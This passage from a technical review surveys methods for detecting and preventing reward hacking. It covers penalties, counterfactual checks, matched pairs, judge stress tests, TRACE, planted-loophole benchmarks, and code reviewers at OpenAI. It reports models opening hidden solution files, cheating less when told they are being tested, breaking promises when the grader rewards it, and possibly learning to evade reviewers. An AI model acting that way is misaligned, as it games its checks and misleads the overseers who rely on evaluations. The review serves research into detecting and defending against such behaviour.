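Here χ² compares how often the two policies visit each combination of state and action. It is the average of (new frequency / reference frequency) − 1 over the new policy's behaviour. Suppose the reference policy blocks a ramp 1% of the time, while the new policy does so 50% of the time and otherwise drives the same way. Then √χ² is 4.9, but it would be 50 if the reference policy blocked the ramp only 0.01% of the time. The more commonly used KL divergence would rise only from 1.6 to 3.9.

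They prove that, measured in standard deviations,

gain in true reward ≥ (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

If the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of 0.8, the policy that blocks ramps half the time is guaranteed to beat the reference policy, which blocks them 1% of the time, only if its proxy reward is at least 2.95 standard deviations higher. The guarantee does not cover policies that enter states the reference policy never visits.

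Penalising only unusual actions may not be enough. In a simulation of diabetes treatment where the proxy gives too much weight to the cost of insulin, a policy can give slightly less insulin each time. Each dose looks normal, but the patient's glucose eventually moves far outside the healthy range. A penalty on the states the policy reaches would detect this.

The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. Higher is better.

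| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato-watering game | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

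The χ² penalty prevented hacking in all four environments, but how much it improved on the reference policy varied. It achieved about 85% of the possible improvement in traffic and glucose control, but only 11% in the pandemic simulation. In a fifth experiment, with a language model, the χ² penalty scored 16.94 and the usual KL penalty 16.81, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

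These results use the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, which a developer could not identify without measuring true reward. The formula for λ does not fully solve this problem because it requires r, the proxy's correlation with true reward.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) consider the penalty's worst-case guarantee weak. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, they instead train the agent against the least favourable true reward consistent with the assumed correlation. This improved worst-case results in five environments, but the same problem remains because the correlation doesn't limit how bad the true reward could be in states the reference policy never visits.

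### Comparing futures with and without a new experience

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) uses a default that changes as the agent changes. Its method, MCVL, compares what the agent would become if it learned from a new experience with what it would become if it did not. MCVL works with agents that store their experiences and train on them repeatedly. The agent also has a value estimator and a reward model, which here predicts the reward for each action.

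1. The agent acts and receives a reward. If the reward is close to the reward model's prediction, the agent stores the experience without further checks.
2. Otherwise, the program makes two copies of the agent. One trains on the stored experiences, and the other trains for the same number of steps with the new experience added.
3. The program runs both copies from the same starting states and scores them with the reward model and value estimator, which stay frozen during the comparison.
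4. If the copy that learned from the new experience scores at least as well as the other, the agent stores the experience. If not, the program discards it and restarts the episode.

The score of a run of n steps is

score = Σ γᵗ × R(sₜ, aₜ) + γⁿ × Q(sₙ, aₙ)

where the sum covers the first n steps, R is the reward model, Q is the value estimator, and γ makes later rewards count for less.

In one game, the agent earns 1 for moving a box up and loses 1 for moving it down. An extra cell gives a reward of 5, but the policy that collects this bonus as often as possible also moves the box down. When the agent first finds the bonus, the copy trained on that experience starts returning to the cell. The frozen reward model was not trained on the bonus, so it penalises this copy for moving the box down, and the program discards the experience.

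The reward model must first learn from experiences that contain no hacking. Opryshko and colleagues collected these experiences for four grid games by using versions without the loophole. For three simulated robots, random movements were enough because they rarely triggered the hack. In one such hack, a robot arm could earn 50 extra points by holding its tip in a small region for 15 consecutive steps.

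In ten runs per environment, the ordinary agents learned to hack, while MCVL's final performance was comparable to that of agents trained on the true reward in all seven environments. But much of this protection came from the clean initial data, and comparing futures was often unnecessary. When Opryshko and colleagues froze the reward model after its initial training and accepted every experience, the agent still matched training on the true reward in five of the seven environments.

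In *Absent Supervisor*, a game that penalises a shortcut only when a supervisor is present, true performance collapsed without the comparison. The forecasts also had to be long enough. Comparing the agent before and after a single training step did not reliably prevent hacking, because its behaviour changed only after the value estimator had begun to favour the hack.

If the evaluator's score is always within ε of the true return, accepting an experience can lower the forecast true return by at most 2ε. This limit applies to each experience separately, so small losses could still add up. Training the robots took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as usual. In the slowest case, the time rose from 65 minutes to 272.

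MCVL cannot correct a mistake that the reward model has already learned. If the boat-racing agent's reward model rewards collecting power-ups, a policy of circling to collect them will score well and pass the check.

### How the default changes the verdict

Research on side effects shows that the choice of default can matter a lot. Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation both penalise an agent for changing what it will be able to do later, compared with a default such as inaction. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) warns that if the default is inaction, the agent is not penalised for harm that inaction would also have caused.

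Suppose a self-driving car is approaching a bend, and going straight on would cause $10,000 of damage to a fence. If the default is to leave the steering wheel alone, the car can hit the fence without a penalty, because the default would have caused the same damage. If the default is to follow the road, the penalty reflects the full $10,000. The second default is clearly better here, but it requires the developer to know what sensible driving looks like, and it can't be applied to an agent that writes software.

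A plain difference reward avoids part of this problem, because changing the default shifts the rewards for all of an agent's actions by the same amount. Hitting the fence would still score $10,000 worse than taking the bend. But the side-effect penalty counts only damage beyond the default, so both actions get a penalty of zero.

The default still matters when the difference is used to judge whether an agent is behaving well. *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) proposes drawing the default from the agent's own past actions, so the developer doesn't have to choose one. But suppose an agent has been gaming its monitor for weeks, earning 10 each time when honest work would earn 6. The default would then reflect that gaming, so doing it again would give a difference of 0, which looks normal, while honest work would give −4.

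A bad reference policy causes similar problems. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, if the reference policy is a reckless driver, a policy that does slightly better is not hacking, even if it still causes crashes. MCVL's default can also go wrong, because the reward model may learn the wrong objective even from clean initial data, and the comparison then preserves that error.

### Estimating an outcome nobody observed

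The simplest way to find out what would have happened otherwise is to return to the same point and try the alternative. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (Castellini, Devlin and colleagues, 2020) points out that a difference reward requires either full knowledge of the reward function or a simulator that the developer can reset. Without either, the developer has to train a model to predict the missing outcome, and that prediction may be wrong. For language models, *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) adds that generating many alternative outputs takes too much computation when the outputs are long.

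An advantage of language models that communicate only through text is that a program can replay their conversations. In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced one message in a recorded conversation and let the later agents continue to the end. Ranking alternative messages by four continuations of each gave a rank correlation of 0.69 with a more thorough ranking based on 16, compared with 0.29 for a value estimator trained on the same runs. Two of the thorough rankings had a correlation of only 0.73 with each other, so there was little room to improve on 0.69.

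Removing an agent's message instead of replacing it introduces a bias, because later agents then receive input they would never normally see. The bias shifts the value of every message at that point by the same amount, so it does not affect which message looks best. It can still distort comparisons between agents, and extra runs do not reduce it.

Replay is accurate only if the record contains everything that affects what happens next, or if the program can redraw any missing random element. Once a customer has read an agent's email, the agent cannot return to the state before the customer read it.

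Opryshko and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by running their forecasts in the real game or robot simulator. They tried a learned simulator only in the box game, where it worked as well. In the tomato-watering game, the agent can step into a bucket that makes every tomato look watered. MCVL prevented this hack only when the simulator used for its forecasts tracked the tomatoes' actual condition rather than how they looked to the agent.

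### Room for improvements that look unlike the default

A penalty strong enough to stop hacking may also stop the agent from finding the best honest policy. Suppose the reference policy earns a proxy reward of 10. The best honest policy earns 20 at a distance of 5 from the reference, and a hack earns 100 at a distance of 10. For the honest policy to beat the reference, the penalty λ must satisfy

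20 − 5λ > 10, so λ < 2

For it to beat the hack,

20 − 5λ > 100 − 10λ, so λ > 16

No penalty strength meets both conditions. The agent prefers the hack to either the honest policy or the reference when the penalty strength is below 9, and stays with the reference when it is above 9.

Opryshko and colleagues checked how often a workable penalty strength existed in their four grid games, using several versions of the penalty. One existed in at most 60% of runs in the box game, at most 30% in the tomato game, and none in a game about collecting rocks and diamonds. In *Absent Supervisor*, one existed in 40% to 100% of runs, depending on the version. This test is demanding, because a penalty that doesn't lead to the best possible policy can still prevent hacking and be useful.

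MCVL can accept unfamiliar behaviour if its evaluator recognises the benefit. This mattered in the box game, where a cruder version that discarded every surprising reward never reached the best performance. But the evaluator became less reliable the more the full game differed from the one it was trained in. When Opryshko and colleagues removed two walls from *Absent Supervisor* after the initial training, the agent found a better route, but MCVL rejected hacks less consistently.

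Comparing an agent only with its own other attempts requires no trusted default, but those attempts may include nothing better. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, trained language models on a text version of *Absent Supervisor* with an algorithm that compares different actions taken from the same state. The models still learned to take the forbidden shortcut, which Çağatan and Zhao attribute to a lack of exploration, since the models never tried the safe route. Trying it might not have helped, though, because the shortcut earned more observed reward whenever the supervisor was absent.

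## Changing one detail and comparing the two results

An agent and its default policy can differ in thousands of ways, so a gap between their results may have many causes. To narrow down the causes, the evaluator can use a matched pair, which is two versions of the same case that differ in one detail, and compare the results. The MONA researchers did this by switching the nationality in each loan application.

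The result should change when the detail matters to the task and stay the same when it doesn't. Suppose a judge gives an essay 8 out of 10. Adding a false claim should lower the score, while turning the paragraphs into bullet points should leave it at 8. A developer needs both tests, because a judge that gives every essay an 8 would pass the bullet-point test.

### Pairs that teach a reward model what matters

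In the comparisons that train a reward model, the better answers are often longer and neater too, and the developer may not know which of these superficial features the reward model has learned to reward. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes Crome, a training method that does not require the developer to list such features. A language model identifies the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy or relevance, then rewrites an answer to make one of them better or worse, changing as little else as possible. The reward model learns to prefer the better version.

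Suppose the question is why leaves turn yellow in autumn. The original answer says that green chlorophyll breaks down and uncovers yellow pigments already in the leaf. The rewrite says that the leaf draws yellow pigment from the soil. The reward model should score the original higher, but the rewrite is also 30 words shorter, so the model could get this pair right just by preferring longer answers.

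Crome therefore uses the same two answers again under an unrelated question, such as how to reset a router. Neither answer is any help, so the correct label is a tie. The difference in length is still there, and a reward model that pays for length now gets the pair wrong. If Δ is the first answer's score minus the second's, the two losses are

loss on an ordinary pair = −log σ(Δ)

loss on a tie = −½ × [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

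The tie loss is lowest when Δ is 0. (The paper's combined formula has a minus sign that would reward unequal scores, but its text makes clear that equal scores are the goal.) Here are the losses for three reward models, including one that gives the original answer 2 extra points for its length and one that gives it 2 extra points for its accuracy.

| What the reward model responds to | Loss on the leaf question | Loss on the router question | Total |
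|---|---|---|---|
| Neither length nor accuracy | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| Length | 0.13 | 1.13 | 1.25 |
| Accuracy, when relevant to the question | 0.13 | 0.69 | 0.82 |

Responding to length is still better than responding to nothing, so style has some value despite one tie, but the tie makes accuracy much better to learn than style.

Srivastava and colleagues tested Crome on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model prefers the better of two answers. They compared Crome with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons. These are the percentages for reward models based on Gemma-2-9B.

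| Training | Average | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.2 | 97.9 | 63.6 | 77.5 | 85.9 |
| RRM | 82.5 | 97.1 | 71.1 | 74.7 | 87.3 |
| Crome | 87.8 | 97.5 | 72.3 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

The gains were smaller with Qwen2.5-7B, where Crome's average was only 1.1 points above RRM's and its hard-chat score was 3.1 points lower. On reWordBench, which alters the text in ways that should not affect the verdict, Crome did better than RRM on 21 of 23 kinds of alteration. Its accuracy there was still 19.8% lower than on RewardBench, compared with 21.5% lower for RRM, so most of the sensitivity to irrelevant changes remained.

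Crome also helped when the reward models had to pick the best of several answers. When they chose from four, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice 28.1% of the time and the ordinary model's 13.9% of the time. When they chose from 32, the figures were 44.8% and 21.9%. The gap widened because there were fewer ties, but Crome won about twice as often as it lost in both cases. Choosing among 32 answers is also mild optimisation, which would seldom turn up an exploit that occurs once in 10,000 outputs.

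The rewrites often change more than intended. For instance, making an answer clearer tends to change its length. The paper's mathematical analysis assumes that each rewrite changes only what was intended, so its guarantee covers an idealised case. Srivastava and colleagues also tried ties made by paraphrasing an answer, but a paraphrase can accidentally alter the content. Moving two existing answers to an unrelated question avoids that risk because it requires no rewriting.

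### Stress-testing a judge during training

A developer can also use altered answers to check whether an agent has started exploiting its judge. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, make five versions of an answer with different formatting and five with different wording, and have the judge score them all. The test compares the average drop in score from each kind of change:

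G = format drop / (format drop + content drop + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If an answer scores 8.2, its reformatted versions average 7.0 and its reworded versions average 7.8, the drops are 1.2 and 0.4 and G is 0.75. The test flags anything above 0.6, so it would flag this answer as one that owes too much of its score to formatting.

The ratio is also 0.75 for drops of 0.03 and 0.01, even though the formatting has hardly affected the judge's score, so a developer should require a minimum drop as well. G is meant to lie between 0 and 1, but it can fall outside that range if a score rises when the wording changes, and in one of the paper's own examples it is 1.63. The "content" changes are also mostly paraphrases and must pass a check that they preserve the meaning. A good judge's score should barely change in response to those, so the content drop is a doubtful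 measure of how much the score depends on quality.

Akter and colleagues use software to catch alterations that change too much. It checks that the original and altered texts have similar meanings and that each implies the other. Human reviewers agreed that 87% of a sample were equivalent. When a formatting change failed the checks, the test's false positive rate rose from 6.2% to 18.3%, but a fallback procedure that included human spot checks lowered it to 4.2%.

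The full system adds two more detectors, one that tracks whether the judge's scores still agree with people's and one that looks for right answers reached by invalid reasoning. Akter and colleagues report 74.2% precision and 78.6% recall on 1,200 answers labelled by people. These match the figures for the best of the eight combinations of task and judge, so they cannot also be the average across all eight. Elsewhere they report 71.7% and 75.2% for the full system on the same answers. About 17% of the answers, or 205, gamed the judge. At the lower rates, the system would flag about 215 answers, 61 of them wrongly, and miss 51 that gamed the judge.

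The same approach works on agents in games and robot simulators, where the test changes the physics slightly. An agent that relies on a simulator bug then tends to lose its reward. Precision was 78.4% and recall was 81.7% on 2,156 episodes.

When the system warned of gaming in a language model's training, it also lowered the scores of heavily formatted answers by 20%, switched judges at random or removed suspect data. People preferred the trained model's answers 60.4% of the time with these measures, compared with 52.1% without them. The warnings typically came three checkpoints (saved versions of the model) before human raters noticed a decline. However, lowering the scores of flagged answers gives the agent a reason to evade the test, as it did with Wong and colleagues' monitors. The system's precision fell to 65.9% against attacks designed with full knowledge of how it works.

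### Cutting the reasoning short

Sometimes the thing to vary is the agent's own reasoning. A model that has found a leaked answer may still write out a page of plausible working, and a monitor that reads the page sees nothing wrong. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, start from the observation that models usually hack because it is easier than solving the problem. If so, a model that is hacking should be able to give a rewarded answer after very little of its reasoning. Their test, called TRACE, works as follows:

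1. The model writes its reasoning and answers the problem.
2. A program keeps only the first part of the reasoning and makes the model answer at once.
3. For mathematics, the program draws five such answers and records the share that earn the proxy reward.
4. It repeats this with more of the reasoning, plots the share against the percentage kept, and measures the area under the curve.

The area lies between 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues treat a response as a hack if its area is larger than the model's average before training. Suppose the program makes five cuts in each of three responses, and all three responses end in a rewarded answer.

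| Response | 0% kept | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard problem, solved honestly | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.28 |
| Hard problem, hacked | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Easy problem, solved honestly | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 |

If the average before training was 0.4, the test flags the hack and passes the honest solution to the hard problem. It also flags the honest solution to the easy problem, because it can't distinguish a model that knows the answer immediately from one that copied it.

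Wang and colleagues tested TRACE on small Qwen models that they had trained with deliberate loopholes. One loophole was a prompt that contained the correct answer disguised as a problem number. Another was a checker that accepted any negative number. They compared TRACE with a 72-billion-parameter monitor (32 billion for code) that read the models' reasoning. They measured each method's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and reaches 1 only if both are perfect. When a 3-billion-parameter model had learned to use leaked answers, TRACE scored nearly 1.0 in mathematics and the monitor scored about 0.7. In coding, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the monitor scored less than 0.1.

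To establish which responses were hacks, they replaced the leaked answer with a wrong one and ran the problem again. If the model had been right before and was now wrong, it had been relying on the leak. This simpler comparison provides more direct evidence than TRACE does, but only a developer who already knows about the leak can run it.

TRACE's main weakness is that it measures effort, and honest work can take little effort. Training can also teach a model to write long reasoning for problems it already knows how to answer, which raises the area on every question. Wang and colleagues suggest adjusting for this by comparing the trained model with the original on questions that have no loophole. Comparing the two models on the same question would be better still, since an early right answer is unremarkable if the original model also gave it early. Answers that are easy to guess cause a similar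 problem. On a question with four options, a model that guesses at random at every cut has an area of about 0.25.

TRACE performed less well in later tests. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) found that it had an F1 score of about 0.6 on code and on multiple-choice logic questions. It scored at most 0.53 early in training on mathematics, before hacking had become dominant, which is when a developer would most want a warning. Their own method sorts responses into two groups by how each response would change the model's parameters if the model trained on it. It scored about 0.8 on code and logic, though someone has to inspect 16 examples from each group to decide which group contains the hacks.

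Nobody has tested what happens when the TRACE score becomes part of the reward. Wang, Joshi and colleagues expect that the model would learn to delay the rewarded answer until the end of its reasoning, which would defeat the test.

### Planting a loophole on purpose

With all of these methods, developers infer hacking from a score or a pattern. They can get firmer evidence by putting a known loophole in the environment and recording whether the agent uses it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) does this for the 89 tasks of Terminal Bench, a benchmark in which agents do programming and other technical work by typing commands. It adds a folder containing each task's reference solution and grading tests. Software on the same system logs any access to these files, so no person or language model has to judge the agent's behaviour afterwards.

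They ran five models on every task under five sets of instructions. The 2,225 runs cost about $2,500 in total. The table shows the percentage of completed runs in which the agent opened the planted files.

| Model | No warning | Avoid any vulnerability | Avoid an information leak | Do not access solutions or tests | Do not read this folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5 | 15.9 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
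| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7 | 17.4 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7 | 11.8 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9 | 25.0 | 5.7 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7 | 59.8 | 52.3 | 7.0 | 16.3 |

The second column of figures is the most realistic, because a developer can always tell an agent not to cheat but cannot warn it about a loophole that nobody has found. The warning not to cheat roughly halved the rate for four of the models. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the files more often with the warning than without it. Chance could explain that increase, since each condition had fewer than 90 runs, but it could not explain the model's high rate under all of the vaguer instructions.

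Roth and colleagues call the benchmark sound but not complete, because every flag records a real access but the benchmark misses agents that cheat in other ways. They therefore treat the rates as a lower bound on hacking. The rates are a lower bound only if every access is a hack, which is debatable when the agent has had no warning. The paper describes the folder's readme file as an instruction not to explore it, but the text in the appendix only explains what the files are for. In one unwarned run, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report and offered to redo the work without them. A person who found the same folder might well have done the same, so the runs with explicit warnings are better evidence of misconduct.

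Agents opened the files more often on harder tasks. In half of the runs where an agent opened them, it first did so in the first quarter, so many agents had not spent long on an honest attempt.

### Telling the agent about the test

The columns of that table are also matched pairs, since each task stays the same while one instruction changes. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports similar results from a larger comparison of this kind, which ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with three prompts and audited all 1,518 runs. The cheating rate was 33.0% with the ordinary prompt and 8.5% with the strictest, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. For four models, however, an anti-cheating prompt increased the rate.

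Mentioning a test in a prompt, unlike forbidding cheating, doesn't tell the agent what to do, so it should make no difference to an agent that behaves the same whether or not anyone is measuring it. In November 2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) added one sentence to the start of a prompt for an environment with a planted opportunity to cheat: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour."

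| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% | −4 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% | −27 points |

A developer who measured Fable 5.2 only with the line would have concluded that it almost never cheats here. Gray Swan's low rates for the newest models could be misleading in the same way if the models recognised the scenarios as tests, though this experiment does not show that they did.

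The result is tentative because it comes from a single environment and what peralice describes as a couple of days' research. Peralice originally called the model paranoid in the post's title, but changed the title after a reader's comment cast doubt on that description. With the extra line, Fable 5.2 may have behaved better because it thought someone was watching, or it may have taken the mention of "agent behaviour" as a hint about what the user wanted. Telling the model in a third version of the prompt that the benchmark measures speed would help separate these explanations.

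According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 contained signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. Anthropic's report gives little or no indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Comparing matched runs with and without the awareness would help estimate the effect.

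### Changing what the agent believes about its grader

A line in a prompt is a weak way to change a model's beliefs, because a capable model may not believe it or may recognise it as part of an experiment. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, instead changes models' beliefs by training them on invented documents. It measures reward-seeking, the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. A reward-seeker may never hack. If it believes that its grader rewards honesty, it will be honest, and ordinary tests cannot distinguish it from a model that is honest because its developers want it to be.

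The researchers make two copies of a model. In a simple case, the first copy trains on articles and textbooks which state that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a loop in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The second copy trains on documents that state the reverse. Both copies then write code, and

grader gap = rate of comprehensions in the first copy − rate in the second

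*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same researchers, explains why they needed to train two copies. Reading thousands of documents about comprehensions might make a model use them more, whoever is said to like them. That effect is much the same in both copies, so comparing them largely cancels it out. The model might also assume that users want whatever graders want, so the documents give users and graders opposing preferences.

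To check the measure, Højmark and colleagues trained three models: one to please users, one to please graders and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each model's largest gap favoured the authority it had learned to please. They also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained to reward hack. Its average grader gap was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

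They then applied the method to intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3, saved during training that aimed only to improve capability. In one task, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it cannot finish without it. According to the documents, either the grader rewards finishing and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished.

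| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version looks like the more honest of the two if it is tested only when it believes that honesty earns reward. The matched copy shows how unreliable that honesty is. This result goes further than the Fable result because the documents specify what the grader rewards and contrast it with what the developers want, whereas a mention of a test leaves the model to guess.

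The documents changed more than the intended belief. Both copies of the early version broke the promise much less often than the same model had before reading any documents, probably because so much text about honesty made honesty more prominent. Comparing the copies removes only the part of this effect that they share. The growth in reward-seeking also varied from task to task. The o3 versions had no safety training, so the figures do not describe the model that OpenAI released. Outsiders could not have done the experiment, because it requires training the model further.

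### Loopholes nobody thought to vary

A matched pair can only reveal a dependence on the detail that it changes. Changing an answer's format, for example, reveals nothing about a false claim that the judge believes in any format. On its own, Akter and colleagues' stress test caught between 11.7% and 18.3% of confident falsehoods, sycophantic agreement and invented citations. The detector that compares the judge's scores with human ratings caught 67% to 71%, but developers use judges to avoid needing those ratings.

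Results from planted loopholes are just as specific to the test used. Roth and colleagues ran four of their five models on two other tests of reward hacking. On ImpossibleBench, where a model can pass only by violating the task's instructions, the models hacked 78% to 100% of the tasks. On EvilGenie, they hacked at most 2%. GLM-5.2 opened the planted files more often than the other three models but hacked least on ImpossibleBench, so a developer choosing the model that hacked least would have chosen differently depending on the test.

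Blocking or forbidding one way of cheating may also lead agents to cheat in another way. In Kouremetis's study, the stricter prompts reduced searches for published solutions, but a larger share of the remaining cheating involved the systems that ran the test. Fable 5.2 rarely took the planted shortcuts in peralice's wider set of environments, but it exploited an accidental flaw in a Terminal Bench 4.0 task. This example again covers only one task and one model, but accidental flaws are the kind that developers most need to know about.

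TRACE partly solves this problem because the developer does not have to guess the loophole first. In one experiment, about a quarter of the training problems contained a leaked answer. Wang, Joshi and colleagues sorted the responses into two groups by their TRACE scores and asked a language model how the groups differed. It correctly identified the problem numbers as the leak, but failed to do so when the groups came from the monitor that read the reasoning. This leak was easy to describe, and real ones may be subtler. Once a developer suspects the problem numbers, though, they can confirm the leak by swapping in a wrong number and rerunning the model.

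## Automated review of code and agent actions at OpenAI and Meta

Most of the critics described so far worked on benchmark problems, where researchers could check the critics' verdicts against known answers. OpenAI and Meta run critics on code that their engineers are about to use. Nobody knows in advance which code contains faults, and engineers can ignore a critic that wastes their time.

### CriticGPT

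OpenAI's early code critic was CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that comments on faults in code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes how it was trained. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, described each bug, and checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Knowing where the bug was made the ranking easier. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict these rankings, then used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT to score well on that model.

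Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of human contractors 63% of the time on errors that ChatGPT had made by itself. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated flawless. When it criticized an answer, a second person who read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer had a substantial problem. Without a critique, a second contractor rated such answers that poorly only 6% of the time.

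Critiques that made more claims caught more bugs but also invented more. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance by generating several critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + weight × number of passages criticised

A larger weight favours recall over precision. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer invented ones. But the code samples were short, and CriticGPT could not look through a repository, the full set of files in a project.

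### When a comment is worth making

OpenAI trained a later reviewer as part of its Codex coding models. It examines pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, judge a comment by its expected value to the engineer who reads it:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

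Suppose a correct comment saves 60 minutes of debugging, any comment takes 5 minutes to check, and a false alarm wastes another 20. If p is the probability that the comment is correct, its value in minutes is

60p − 5 − 20(1 − p) = 80p − 25

This is positive when p is above 25/80, or about 31%. A comment with a 50% chance of being correct gains 15 minutes on average, while one with a 20% chance loses 9. The threshold depends heavily on how much time a correct comment saves.

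| Time saved if the comment is correct | Confidence needed |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | Never worth making |
| 20 minutes | 63% |
| 60 minutes | 31% |
| 10 hours | 4% |

A reviewer should therefore report a possible data leak even if the concern is probably mistaken, but should not mention typos in a private notebook, even definite ones.

The time lost to checking comments and to false alarms is hard to estimate. In a talk with the same title as the post, Trębacz (2025) described spending an hour on comments that looked wrong before discovering that the reviewer was right. If every comment took an hour to check, one that saved 60 minutes would never be worth making. False alarms can also do more harm than wasting time, because engineers may stop reading the comments. If that raised the harm of a false alarm from the equivalent of 20 lost minutes to 60, the threshold would rise from 31% to 54%.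 OpenAI accepted somewhat lower recall to keep engineers from ignoring the comments, and lets developers adjust the balance between recall and false alarms with written instructions for each project.

### More context and more computation

Most earlier automated reviewers saw only the changed lines, sometimes with a little surrounding code. A change to a function can look correct in isolation and still break another file that uses it. When Trębacz and colleagues let GPT-5 read the whole repository and run code, it found more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training it for code review improved the results further. Experienced engineers judged the comments, although Trębacz notes that they found this hard for code they did not maintain.

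Trębacz and colleagues also varied the inference budget, the amount of text the reviewer could generate. They tested it on problems that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed. The reviewer found a large share of the serious problems even with a small fraction of the budget used to write the code. A larger budget mainly reduced false alarms and made the reviewer's confidence more accurate.

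Recall was lower on Codex-written code than on human-written code at every budget, and it fell faster as the budget shrank. The test probably overstates recall in both cases, because it leaves out every problem that the earlier reviewer missed. It also doesn't count new problems that the reviewer finds when it has more time.

### Whether authors act on the comments

By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day outside OpenAI and every one inside it. It commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex. Authors changed the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. Earlier work cited in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) found that about 60–70% of language models' review comments remained unresolved, so OpenAI's reviewer seems to do better.

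These uptake rates can differ from precision because an author may accept a wrong comment, especially if Codex makes the change, or ignore a correct one. People may also care less about code they did not write, which could explain part of the gap between 46% and 53%.

Uptake also doesn't measure missed faults. Suppose a coding agent's work contains 40 faults, the reviewer comments on 30, and authors act on 15 of the comments. If the agent learns to hide half of each kind of fault from the reviewer, it makes 15 comments and authors act on seven or eight. Uptake is still about 50%, and the drop in comments looks like an improvement in the code.

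Codex's coder and reviewer are the same underlying model, which may fail to recognise its own kinds of mistake. Codex often reviews its own code outside OpenAI too. According to *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), it reviewed 54.1% of the Codex-written pull requests that the study counted as having an AI review. The equivalent share for Claude Code was 0.5%.

To watch for a coder that learns to avoid its own reviewer, Trębacz and colleagues compare how often the reviewer finds problems worth fixing in Codex-written and human-written code. They consider the reviewer similarly effective on both. However, its recall, a more direct measure of missed faults, is lower on Codex-written code. This may mean only that Codex's remaining bugs are harder to find, so it does not show that Codex has learned to evade review.

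OpenAI also reports that fewer accepted pull requests now need later bug fixes, but there was no comparison group, so other improvements could explain the decline. Trębacz warns that engineers have begun to rely on the reviewer and may treat its approval as proof that code is safe.

### A separate grader for training

When OpenAI trains Codex to write code, it grades the code with a different reviewer from the one it deploys. Nobody has to read the objections during training, so the grader can aim for high recall and tolerate more false alarms. It can also use extra information about the task, whereas the deployed reviewer often has to infer what the developer wanted. Trębacz and colleagues add that a coding model trained to satisfy its grader may develop overly cautious or stylised habits that make later review worse.

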